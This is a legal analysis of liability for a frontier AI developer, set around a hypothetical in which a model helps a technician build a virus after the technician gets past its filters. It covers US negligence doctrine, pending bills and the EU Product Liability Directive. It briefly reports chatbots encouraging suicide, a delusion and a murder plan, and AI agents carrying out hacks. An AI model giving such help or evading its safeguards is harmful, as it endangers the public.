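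The Attorney General's options on Wednesday depend on the framework the company published. If it has the same text as OpenAI's, the missing justification is a breach. The state could then ask a court under the Unfair Competition Law to suspend the release until the company has determined that the risk is acceptable. If the company published a text like Anthropic's voluntary policy and followed it, the state would have to argue that an honest release was "unfair" or a nuisance, and would probably fail. New York could act immediately against a misleading launch announcement, but cannot rely on the RAISE Act until 1 January.

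The Commerce Department could send the company a letter on Monday, the day before the launch, requiring a licence before any foreign national used the model. It would not have to wait for the transparency report or find that the company had broken a promise. The company would have to drop its European customers, and it would have to postpone the whole launch unless it could tell which of its users in the United States were foreign nationals.

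## Negligence claims after a catastrophe

If no authority stops the example developer's launch, a court may not examine the release until after a disaster. In an American negligence case, the claimants must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. The developer's inability to show that its model's risk was acceptable does not amount to a breach. The claimants would do best to identify a cheap precaution that the company skipped. Even if they won, the company might be unable to pay them.

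In this hypothetical case, the company launches on 15 December 2026 without changing its filters. In September 2027 a former laboratory technician releases an engineered virus in Los Angeles. About 4,000 people die, and the total loss is $50 billion. Police find eleven weeks of conversations on the technician's laptop, in which the technician got past the filters and obtained advice on failed experiments. The families sue in a California court.

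Before a catastrophe, its future victims have no injury to sue over. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

### A duty to strangers

California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. People do not usually have to protect strangers from criminals, but in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) the California Supreme Court explained that this exception covers only defendants who did nothing to create or increase the danger. The families would argue that the company increased the danger by releasing a model that could instruct an attacker.

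The company would answer that almost anything useful also helps some criminals. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to steal cryptocurrency, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. Courts have often ruled that ordinary sellers owe no duty at all. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check whether their customers have valid licences. Ramakrishnan also rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open where the boundary lies.

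Courts also worry about the number of claims. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who said she had caught COVID-19 through his job. The infection was foreseeable, but a duty to every worker's household would have put too great a burden on employers and courts. The example developer would cite this case against the families of people who caught the virus third or fourth hand. The families could reply that the developer had helped someone make a virus, while the employer had only failed to keep one out of its workplace.

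New York's courts may be less receptive. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were remote from the criminals. That reasoning fits a developer that publishes its model's weights much better than one that runs the model on its own servers, where it can see and refuse each request. On these facts a California court would probably find a duty, although no appellate decision on AI misuse appears to settle the question.

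### Hand's formula

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury, and the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability P multiplied by the loss L.

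Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. Suppose the precaution would have cost the example developer $200 million. Dividing that by the $50 billion loss gives 0.004, so the test required the precaution if it would have lowered the probability of the loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. A cut from 1 percent to 0.5 percent passes the test because it saves $250 million in expected losses, while a cut from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent fails because it saves only $150 million.

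California juries decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. They are not given the Hand formula, but they weigh the same considerations, and the formula shows what a party must prove if it argues with numbers. Here those numbers are missing. The families' expert might estimate that a stricter release would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, while the company's expert might estimate 0.01 percentage points. If the jurors cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth, the families lose, because they must prove that a breach is more likely than not.

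However, claimants may choose which omitted precaution to argue about. Suppose an identity check for advanced biology questions would have cost $5 million, including the inconvenience to honest researchers. The company had a duty to adopt the check if it would have cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. An expert who cannot say whether a measure would have cut the probability by 0.4 points may be quite confident that it would have cut it by 0.01. An unknown probability is therefore a good defense only when the omitted precaution was expensive.

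The jury must judge the company by what it knew or should have known in December 2026, which is hard to do after 4,000 deaths. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group wanted the precaution, but more than half of the second group found negligence. Jurors may likewise treat the risk from an AI model as obvious in hindsight, even if nobody knew its probability beforehand.

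### Failing to find out

Negligence depends on what a company should have known, so not knowing about a danger is no defence if a reasonable investigation would have revealed it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert and said that they had a duty to test their products. The example developer gave its outside testers only a few weeks, so the families could argue that it should have given the testers another month.

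Testing reduces risk only if the results can change the decision to release. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the model could give expert-level help, a 60 percent chance that another month of tests would have revealed that ability if it existed, and a 2 percent chance of a $50 billion attack if a capable model was released unrestricted. If the company would have restricted the model after a clear result, testing would have cut the chance of an attack by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.24 percentage points, and the expected loss by $120 million. The company owed the tests if the delay cost $50 million, but not if it cost $200 million.

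This argument depends on whether better tests existed. If the company had already run the best tests in the field, another inconclusive month of testing would have changed nothing. If it had saved money on testing, the families would still have to prove that more tests would probably have led to a safer release. They could just meet that standard if the tests had a 60 percent chance of finding the capability, but they would fail at 40 percent. A company that tested badly may therefore benefit because nobody knows what good tests would have shown.

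Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious flaw in relying on liability. A worrying test result can become the claimants' strongest evidence, and developers can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. The prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, similarly find that developers' opacity about tests and safeguards makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. They draw on liability frameworks from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, and propose that developers document their safety work more thoroughly. Such rules would help claimants most where developers now have a reason to avoid keeping records.

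### Shifting the burden of proof

Courts sometimes help claimants who cannot get at the evidence. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from the accident alone. The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. In California, the defendant must then produce some evidence of care, and once it does, the claimant must prove carelessness in the ordinary way. The doctrine fits bioterrorism less well than falling barrels, because a determined attacker might get past a careful company's filters.

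Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI, the behavioral malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A bolder variant would make the developer prove that it took care. One possible test for a malfunction is whether the model acted against the developer's specific intentions. A model that helped to repair a virus despite filters meant to prevent such help would arguably qualify. But the proposal grew out of cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or fed a delusion, whereas the attacker here worked for weeks to make the filters fail. The company could argue that deliberately defeating the filters does not amount to a malfunction of the model.

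*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be more useful to the families. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The families could argue that proper testing would likewise have produced the missing evidence, so the company should have to prove that the test results would not have changed its decision.

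This would largely remove the advantage of not testing. But the families would first have to establish that the company had a duty to run the extra tests. The motel had broken a safety statute, whereas no American statute sets how much time outside testers must get, so a court might reasonably hesitate to extend the case that far.

### What rivals do

The company would probably point out that its rivals also give outside testers only a few weeks. Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing storm warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Tug companies did not generally supply receivers, but Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new and available devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

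Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. Custom should carry less weight among a handful of frontier developers than in an old trade with thousands of firms, because a few competitors in a hurry can easily settle on the same poor practice. A company that does less than its rivals is in a much worse position than one that matches them. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that developers may substantially increase their liability exposure if they do not use industry-leading safety practices. It also concludes that liability for misuse will probably differ markedly between states.

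In *The T.J. Hooper*, radios existed and were cheap, so Hand could name the device that the tugs lacked. The families would likewise need to name a safeguard that someone had already built, such as an identity check or a better filter. They could not use the case to fault the developer for skipping a test that nobody has invented.

### The company's own words and SB 53

Claimants must also show that the company could have foreseen this general kind of harm. This is easy to show when developers have published statements that they "cannot rule out" dangerous help from their models. A court can admit a company's own statement as evidence against it, and the families would also obtain the board's one-page summary. The transparency report that SB 53 requires adds to this evidence, because it summarises the company's assessments of what the Act calls a "foreseeable and material risk".

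A "cannot rule out" statement does not show how likely the harm was, since it is equally true whether the chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. It may help the defence by showing that the company looked for the danger and warned people about it. A company that then added strong filters can present the statement as its reason for doing so, but if it released the model without protection, the statement shows that it knew of the possible danger and went ahead anyway. In California, claimants can also seek punitive damages if they show by clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety and that its conduct was despicable.

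Complying with SB 53 would not by itself protect the company. Courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care that a jury may find insufficient, and SB 53 expressly leaves other duties in place. Its finding on "due care" ties that care to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to Hand's formula, under which the necessary care grows with the expected loss. The finding creates no duty, but a court deciding whether to recognise one could take it as a sign that the California Legislature expected ordinary negligence law to apply.

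If the company violated SB 53, that could help the families a great deal. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute aims to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Publishing the transparency report a week late would not have caused the attack, but releasing the model without determining that its risk was acceptable might have caused it, if the company had promised in its framework to withhold any model until it made that determination.

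The families would then not need to estimate a probability to prove breach. The company would object that the presumption applies to rules made by public bodies, and that it wrote its framework itself. It would also object that only the Attorney General may sue under SB 53. The families could reply that the statute requires companies to comply with their frameworks, and that their own claim is for negligence, with the violation serving only as evidence. No court appears to have decided the question. If the families are right, a precise promise carries more liability risk than a vague one, which gives developers another reason to promise little.

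### Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain

Causation has a factual part and a legal one. The factual question is whether the model's help was a substantial factor in the attack. Nobody could safely test whether the model's advice would work before the release, but after the attack investigators can compare the virus with the advice in the transcripts, which may close this part of the evidence gap. The company would look for proof that the attacker already knew the technique or had found it in a textbook.

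If the attacker had also questioned two other companies' models, each developer might blame the others. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior 2024) considers whether existing doctrines, including market share liability, can handle AI harms. The California Supreme Court adopted that doctrine in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell who had made the pills. The court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. The doctrine fits chatbots poorly because their answers, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable, and the transcripts may show which answer mattered.

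A deliberate crime by someone else often relieves a company of responsibility, but not if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a builder who leaves a ladder against a house is not responsible if a passer-by uses it to hit someone, but a security firm that leaves a bank's door unlocked cannot avoid responsibility for a robbery by blaming the robber.

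Courts have used this distinction in terrorism cases. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) and *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), federal appeals courts rejected claims against makers of fertiliser or its ingredients after the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City. The bombers had turned a lawful farm product into explosives, and the courts considered the makers too remote from the crimes. But in 2003 the judge in the September 11 litigation refused to dismiss claims against the airlines, the security companies and Boeing, because airport screening and cockpit doors exist partly to stop hijackers.

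The example developer is more like the airlines than the defendants in the fertiliser cases. It installed its filters to stop people like this attacker, and it knew that outside testers had partly bypassed them. If it was careless to leave the filters that weak, it was careless because an attack like this could follow. The fertiliser cases would be more useful to a developer whose model gave general chemistry lessons and who had no reason to think any user was dangerous.

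### Strict liability for dangerous activities

People who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the same rule should apply to frontier AI development, which he compares to setting off dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Claimants would no longer have to prove breach, so courts would not need Hand's formula or the unknown probability it requires.

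Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gave a further reason in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). Courts in negligence cases tend to focus on particular precautions and seldom consider whether the defendant should have carried on the activity at all. This approach suits driving, where people know which precautions work, better than a technology that nobody yet knows how to make reliably safe.

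The families' case would still not fit the existing rule easily. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a "highly significant" risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A terrorist does not take reasonable care, so the rule fits criminal misuse of a model much less well than a model's escape from its developer's control. The families must also show that the risk was highly significant, which is hard when its probability is unknown. The activity might even count as being in common usage, because more than a billion people use frontier models, although few companies train them.

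To defeat the negligence claim, the company will argue that it did everything possible and that no known precaution would have prevented the attack. The more convincing this argument is, the more the company's business resembles blasting, which is subject to strict liability because reasonable care cannot eliminate its danger.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they do not collect all the benefits. A company liable for every misdiagnosis might stop its model from answering medical questions, even if the answers saved many more people than they killed. Weil would let governments subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the company's incentive to block each risky answer. A subsidy targeted at particular capabilities could, but legislatures are unlikely to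 enact one, and administering it would take much expertise.

This objection seems strong for medical advice but weaker for expert help with pathogens. Few people need such help, and a company can check who they are, so strict liability would mainly push it to run those checks. But a court could not easily confine the rule to pathogens, and no American court appears to have declared AI development abnormally dangerous.

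### What courts have decided so far

Claimants could also rely on product liability if a model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, whereas the EU's new rules settle the question by statute. The classification matters a great deal in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that could not show before release that the risk was acceptable would face much the same question at trial and would bear the burden of proof.

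The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed. She held that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

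*Garcia* concerned harm to a user, but the suits closest to the example concern users who attacked someone else. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, a bank acting for a dead woman's estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her son's delusion that she was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. A later complaint, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. A ruling on whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty would be the best guide yet to a bioterrorism case, although each suit involves a single victim whom the user had named.

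OpenAI faces many more suits. Eight state attorneys general sued it on one day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. According to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026), these suits combine negligence with product liability, so a California court may decide whether a chatbot is a product.

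The agent hacks of 2026 feature in Florida's consumer-protection suit, but nobody appears to have obtained a negligence ruling over them. Such claims are difficult because courts seldom allow recovery in negligence for purely financial loss, and the hacks injured no one physically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' doubts that American law covers rogue agents. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

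### Bills to widen or narrow liability

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, which leaves companies to fight over who pays (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Most of the bills in Congress respond to the hacks. One by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley is at odds with the White House and much of his party on this (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A chatbot that advises a terrorist is not obviously an agent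 in the sense these bills use, so the families might gain little from either.

Other proposals would create a general federal duty. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would largely settle whether a model is a product. A March 2026 discussion draft would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm thinks the draft's savings clause may leave much state law intact.

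In September 2026, senators were also negotiating a bill that would matter more to a developer with inconclusive tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer would have to prove that it was taking those steps, but not that its model was safe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Its exact wording would determine whether it also displaced ordinary negligence claims.

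Some bills would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield them from certain suits over professionals' use of AI if they published technical documentation about their models. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further. As introduced, it would protect a frontier developer from liability for mass deaths or disasters costing at least $1 billion if the company had published its safety documents and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The families would then have to prove that the company consciously ignored a serious risk. The board's summary would be their best evidence, so a company whose board had never asked for one would be safer from liability. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

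### More harm than anyone can pay for

If the families proved their case, the law would provide compensation for deaths and injuries, but not for every other loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost income after a leak from a gas storage facility near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. Restaurants and studios that closed during the epidemic would probably recover nothing.

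Suppose a court awarded families $40 billion for deaths and the company had $20 billion in assets. The families would get at most half of the award, and less after secured lenders were paid. Shareholders would lose their investment but would not ordinarily have to pay anything more.

This also weakens the incentive to be careful beforehand. Under Hand's formula, the company had to take a $200 million precaution if doing so would cut the probability of a $50 billion loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. But a company that can lose only $20 billion saves money by taking that precaution only if the probability falls by more than one percentage point. If the reduction is between 0.4 and one percentage point, the law requires the precaution, but it costs the company more than it can expect to save.

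Insurance would cover little of the difference. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which would pay at most 0.75 percent of $40 billion. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer has to price the risk with no better evidence than the company has.

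In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could pay compensation, so courts should charge for that risk through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a model causes $100 million in damage in an accident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe. The court would add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of that catastrophe. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that Weil also proposes compulsory insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities.

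The proposal is ingenious, but a jury would need the figure of 1 in 10,000, which nobody has when the evidence is missing. The awards Weil proposes would also go beyond existing law. California allows punitive damages only for serious wrongdoing, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, and proposes basing the extra damages mainly on accidents closely related to the uninsurable risk.

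Other scholars would rely less on lawsuits. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan now argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because it punishes companies for learning about risks. He calls for regulators or neutral experts who can check the work before release. This seems the stronger position when a developer cannot show its risk is acceptable, because a court can decide whether the company was careless but cannot run the missing tests in time.

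Courts are also slow. *Garcia*, which concerned one death, took 15 months from complaint to settlement, without a trial. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the Supreme Court did not settle the size of the punitive damages until 2008. On that timetable, families suing over the September 2027 catastrophe would still be in court in 2046, long after the company had replaced the model.

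## Product liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

In the EU, a developer will have to compensate people injured by a defective model, however much care it took. The victims must still prove the defect and that it caused their injury, but a court will presume one or both under certain conditions. A developer that could not show before release that its model's risk was acceptable may find these presumptions hard to rebut. The rules do not require a safety case or let anyone stop a release.

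The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products released on or after 9 December 2026, a start date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by a day. Models released earlier, such as Claude Fable 5.2 in November, stay under the old rules unless the developer later modifies them substantially.

### Models as products

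Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product, and under recital 13 this applies whether customers install the software or use it in the cloud. The same recital treats AI system providers as manufacturers. The directive does not mention general-purpose models separately, but they are software, and a company that supplies one to other firms can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Open-source software is exempt only if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity.

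The developer's best objection is that information is not a product under recital 13. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice on growing a virus is also just information. The victims would answer that the software is defective because it should have refused. Their argument seems better because the directive expressly covers AI systems, many of which produce text, but no court has decided the point.

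If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable as well, so victims do not have to pursue an American developer in America. The directive's definition of an authorised representative seems wide enough to include the one that non-EU developers must appoint under the AI Act. That representative may therefore be liable for a catastrophe, although the job is largely administrative.

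### Who may claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though their heirs, their insurers and organisations acting for them may bring the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. Companies therefore cannot use these rules to recover the cost of an AI agent's attack on their servers. Lost income can be recovered only if it results from damage the directive covers.

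National law may no longer cap a developer's total liability. Germany's old act limited liability for personal injuries from the same defect to €85 million, or about €21,000 per death if a defect killed 4,000 people. Under the new rules, the developer's assets and insurance limit compensation in practice.

### When a model is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a bystander who has never used a chatbot can rely on it. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the developer presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and a biology filter is arguably another.

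Disclosing a danger does not cure a defect. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". If a developer admitted in a transparency report that its tests were inconclusive, the admission would largely protect it from a penalty in California, but would not make the model any safer for someone whom an attacker infects.

A model is not defective merely because its developer cannot show that its risk is acceptable. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker can be defective because it belongs to a group with an abnormal risk of failure, even if nobody shows that the particular device would have failed. In that case, however, the manufacturer knew that the risk was higher than normal. A developer with inconclusive tests does not know whether its model's risk is abnormal, and victims would have to show that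 it is.

The developer will also argue that terrorism is not a reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 31 extends that term to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples are inattentive workers and children. But under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The drafters evidently accepted that a product can be defective because it is too easy to abuse. Jailbreaking a model resembles exploiting such a vulnerability, so the victims would have a good argument if the model's filters were weaker than people could reasonably expect.

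German courts have explained in more detail what safety people may expect. In a 2009 case about airbags that had inflated without a crash, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must adopt the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable. If a danger remains, a court must weigh its nature, its probability and the product's benefits to decide whether the manufacturer should have sold the product at all. Article 55 of the AI Act does not expressly address that last question. The German approach also brings liability for a bad design fairly close to negligence, even though victims do not have to prove fault.

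### Safety requirements in the AI Act

A breach of another law can establish a defect, or at least a presumption of one. For the presumption under Article 10(2)(b), the claimant must show that the product does not comply with mandatory product safety requirements that aim to protect against the kind of damage suffered. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is mandatory, and it aims to protect public health. But it governs what the developer does, and a court might read "product safety requirements" as covering only rules about the product itself. Victims would reply that the duty is meant to prevent the release of models without proper mitigation.

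If the victims are right, the presumption would still apply only to a developer that breached Article 55, not to one that had run the best tests available and used proportionate safeguards. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so releasing a model contrary to its Measure 4.2 does not trigger the presumption, though a court could count the broken commitment among the circumstances it considers. The court must also take account of relevant interventions by an authority, such as a restriction that the Commission requested after the launch. Under recital 34, such an intervention does not create a presumption by itself.

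### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence at the developer's disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. According to recital 42, evidence includes documents the developer has to create by compiling what it already has. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not protect messages to and from in-house lawyers, so an in-house lawyer's email about whether to delay a launch might have to be disclosed.

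If nobody ran a test, the developer has no results to disclose. The directive partly makes up for this with presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut.

| What the claimant must establish | What the court presumes | Use against a developer with an evidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Strong if it hides test results, none if it never ran the tests |
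| The product breaches mandatory safety requirements against this kind of damage | Defect | Depends on whether Article 55 counts and whether the developer breached it |
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect | Better suited to an agent that deletes a user's photographs than to a terrorist's jailbreak |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Weak, because recital 47 relies mainly on similar cases and there are none |
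| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The most useful one |

The last presumption, in Article 10(4), applies when the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a relevant factor, and claimants do not have to prove the difficulties or explain how the AI system works. They must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

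How much the presumption helps victims depends on the country. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance, based on the evidence, that the attacker would have failed without the model. In Germany, a judge must ordinarily be practically certain, so the victims would lose without the presumption. With it, they would win on causation unless the company rebutted it. In Ireland, 65 percent is already enough in an ordinary civil case, so the presumption adds little. At 30 percent, the victims would probably lose in both countries, although the directive does not define "likely".

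The presumption therefore reduces what a claimant must prove when the evidence is uncertain, but it does not make the developer prove that its model was safe. Recital 48 describes its purpose as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Once the claimant has met the lower standard, the developer needs its own evidence to rebut the presumption, and a company whose tests never settled what the model could do may have little.

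### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

Under Article 11(1)(e), a developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the company itself knew (Recital 52). A developer can meet the state-of-the-art standard for testing by using the best methods, but for this defence it must also prove that those methods could not have found the defect.

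It is unclear whether the defence helps a developer that suspected a danger but could not confirm it. Courts have disagreed in similar cases, where hospitals knew that some donated blood carried a virus but could not tell which bags. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), an Amsterdam court accepted the defence because no test could have detected HIV in the blood that infected the patient. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London rejected it for hepatitis C, reasoning that the defence does not cover known risks.

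The developer is in a somewhat better position than the blood services, which knew that some bags were infected. But in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice's Advocate General argued that even one isolated scientific opinion that a product may be dangerous is enough to exclude the defence, because the risk is then no longer unforeseeable. The Advocate General's opinion does not bind any court. If judges follow it, a developer cannot use the defence when its own expert testers rated the model as equal to a specialist, and its board's written doubts would be further proof that the risk was foreseeable. The defence would still be available to a company whose model showed no such ability in any test until someone invented a better test.

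Knowledge that emerges after release can also count against the developer. Article 4 treats a product as within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and under recital 52 the relevant knowledge includes what becomes known throughout that period. If a researcher publishes a reliable jailbreak in March 2027 and an attacker uses it in September, the developer can hardly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable.

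Member states may also exclude the defence. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products. Nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, chose to keep the defence (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated August 2026).

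### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

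A person cannot ordinarily rely on a directive directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline for implementing it, courts would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and victims might sue the state for the delay. The law of the country where the victim lives usually applies, if the product is on sale there. People infected by the same virus in Vienna, Helsinki and Munich could therefore have different rights against the same developer.

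Countries may also differ on proof. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may be unlawful because the directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's limits such orders to how the company presents its evidence.

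### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Anyone these rules do not cover needs a claim based on fault, which the directive leaves to national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

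Without it, a company whose servers an AI agent has attacked must prove the developer's fault, its own damage and the causal link under ordinary national rules. People harmed by a model still in testing must do the same, because a manufacturer is not liable under the new rules if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The loss is limited because the proposed disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and would not have applied to most tests of general-purpose models.

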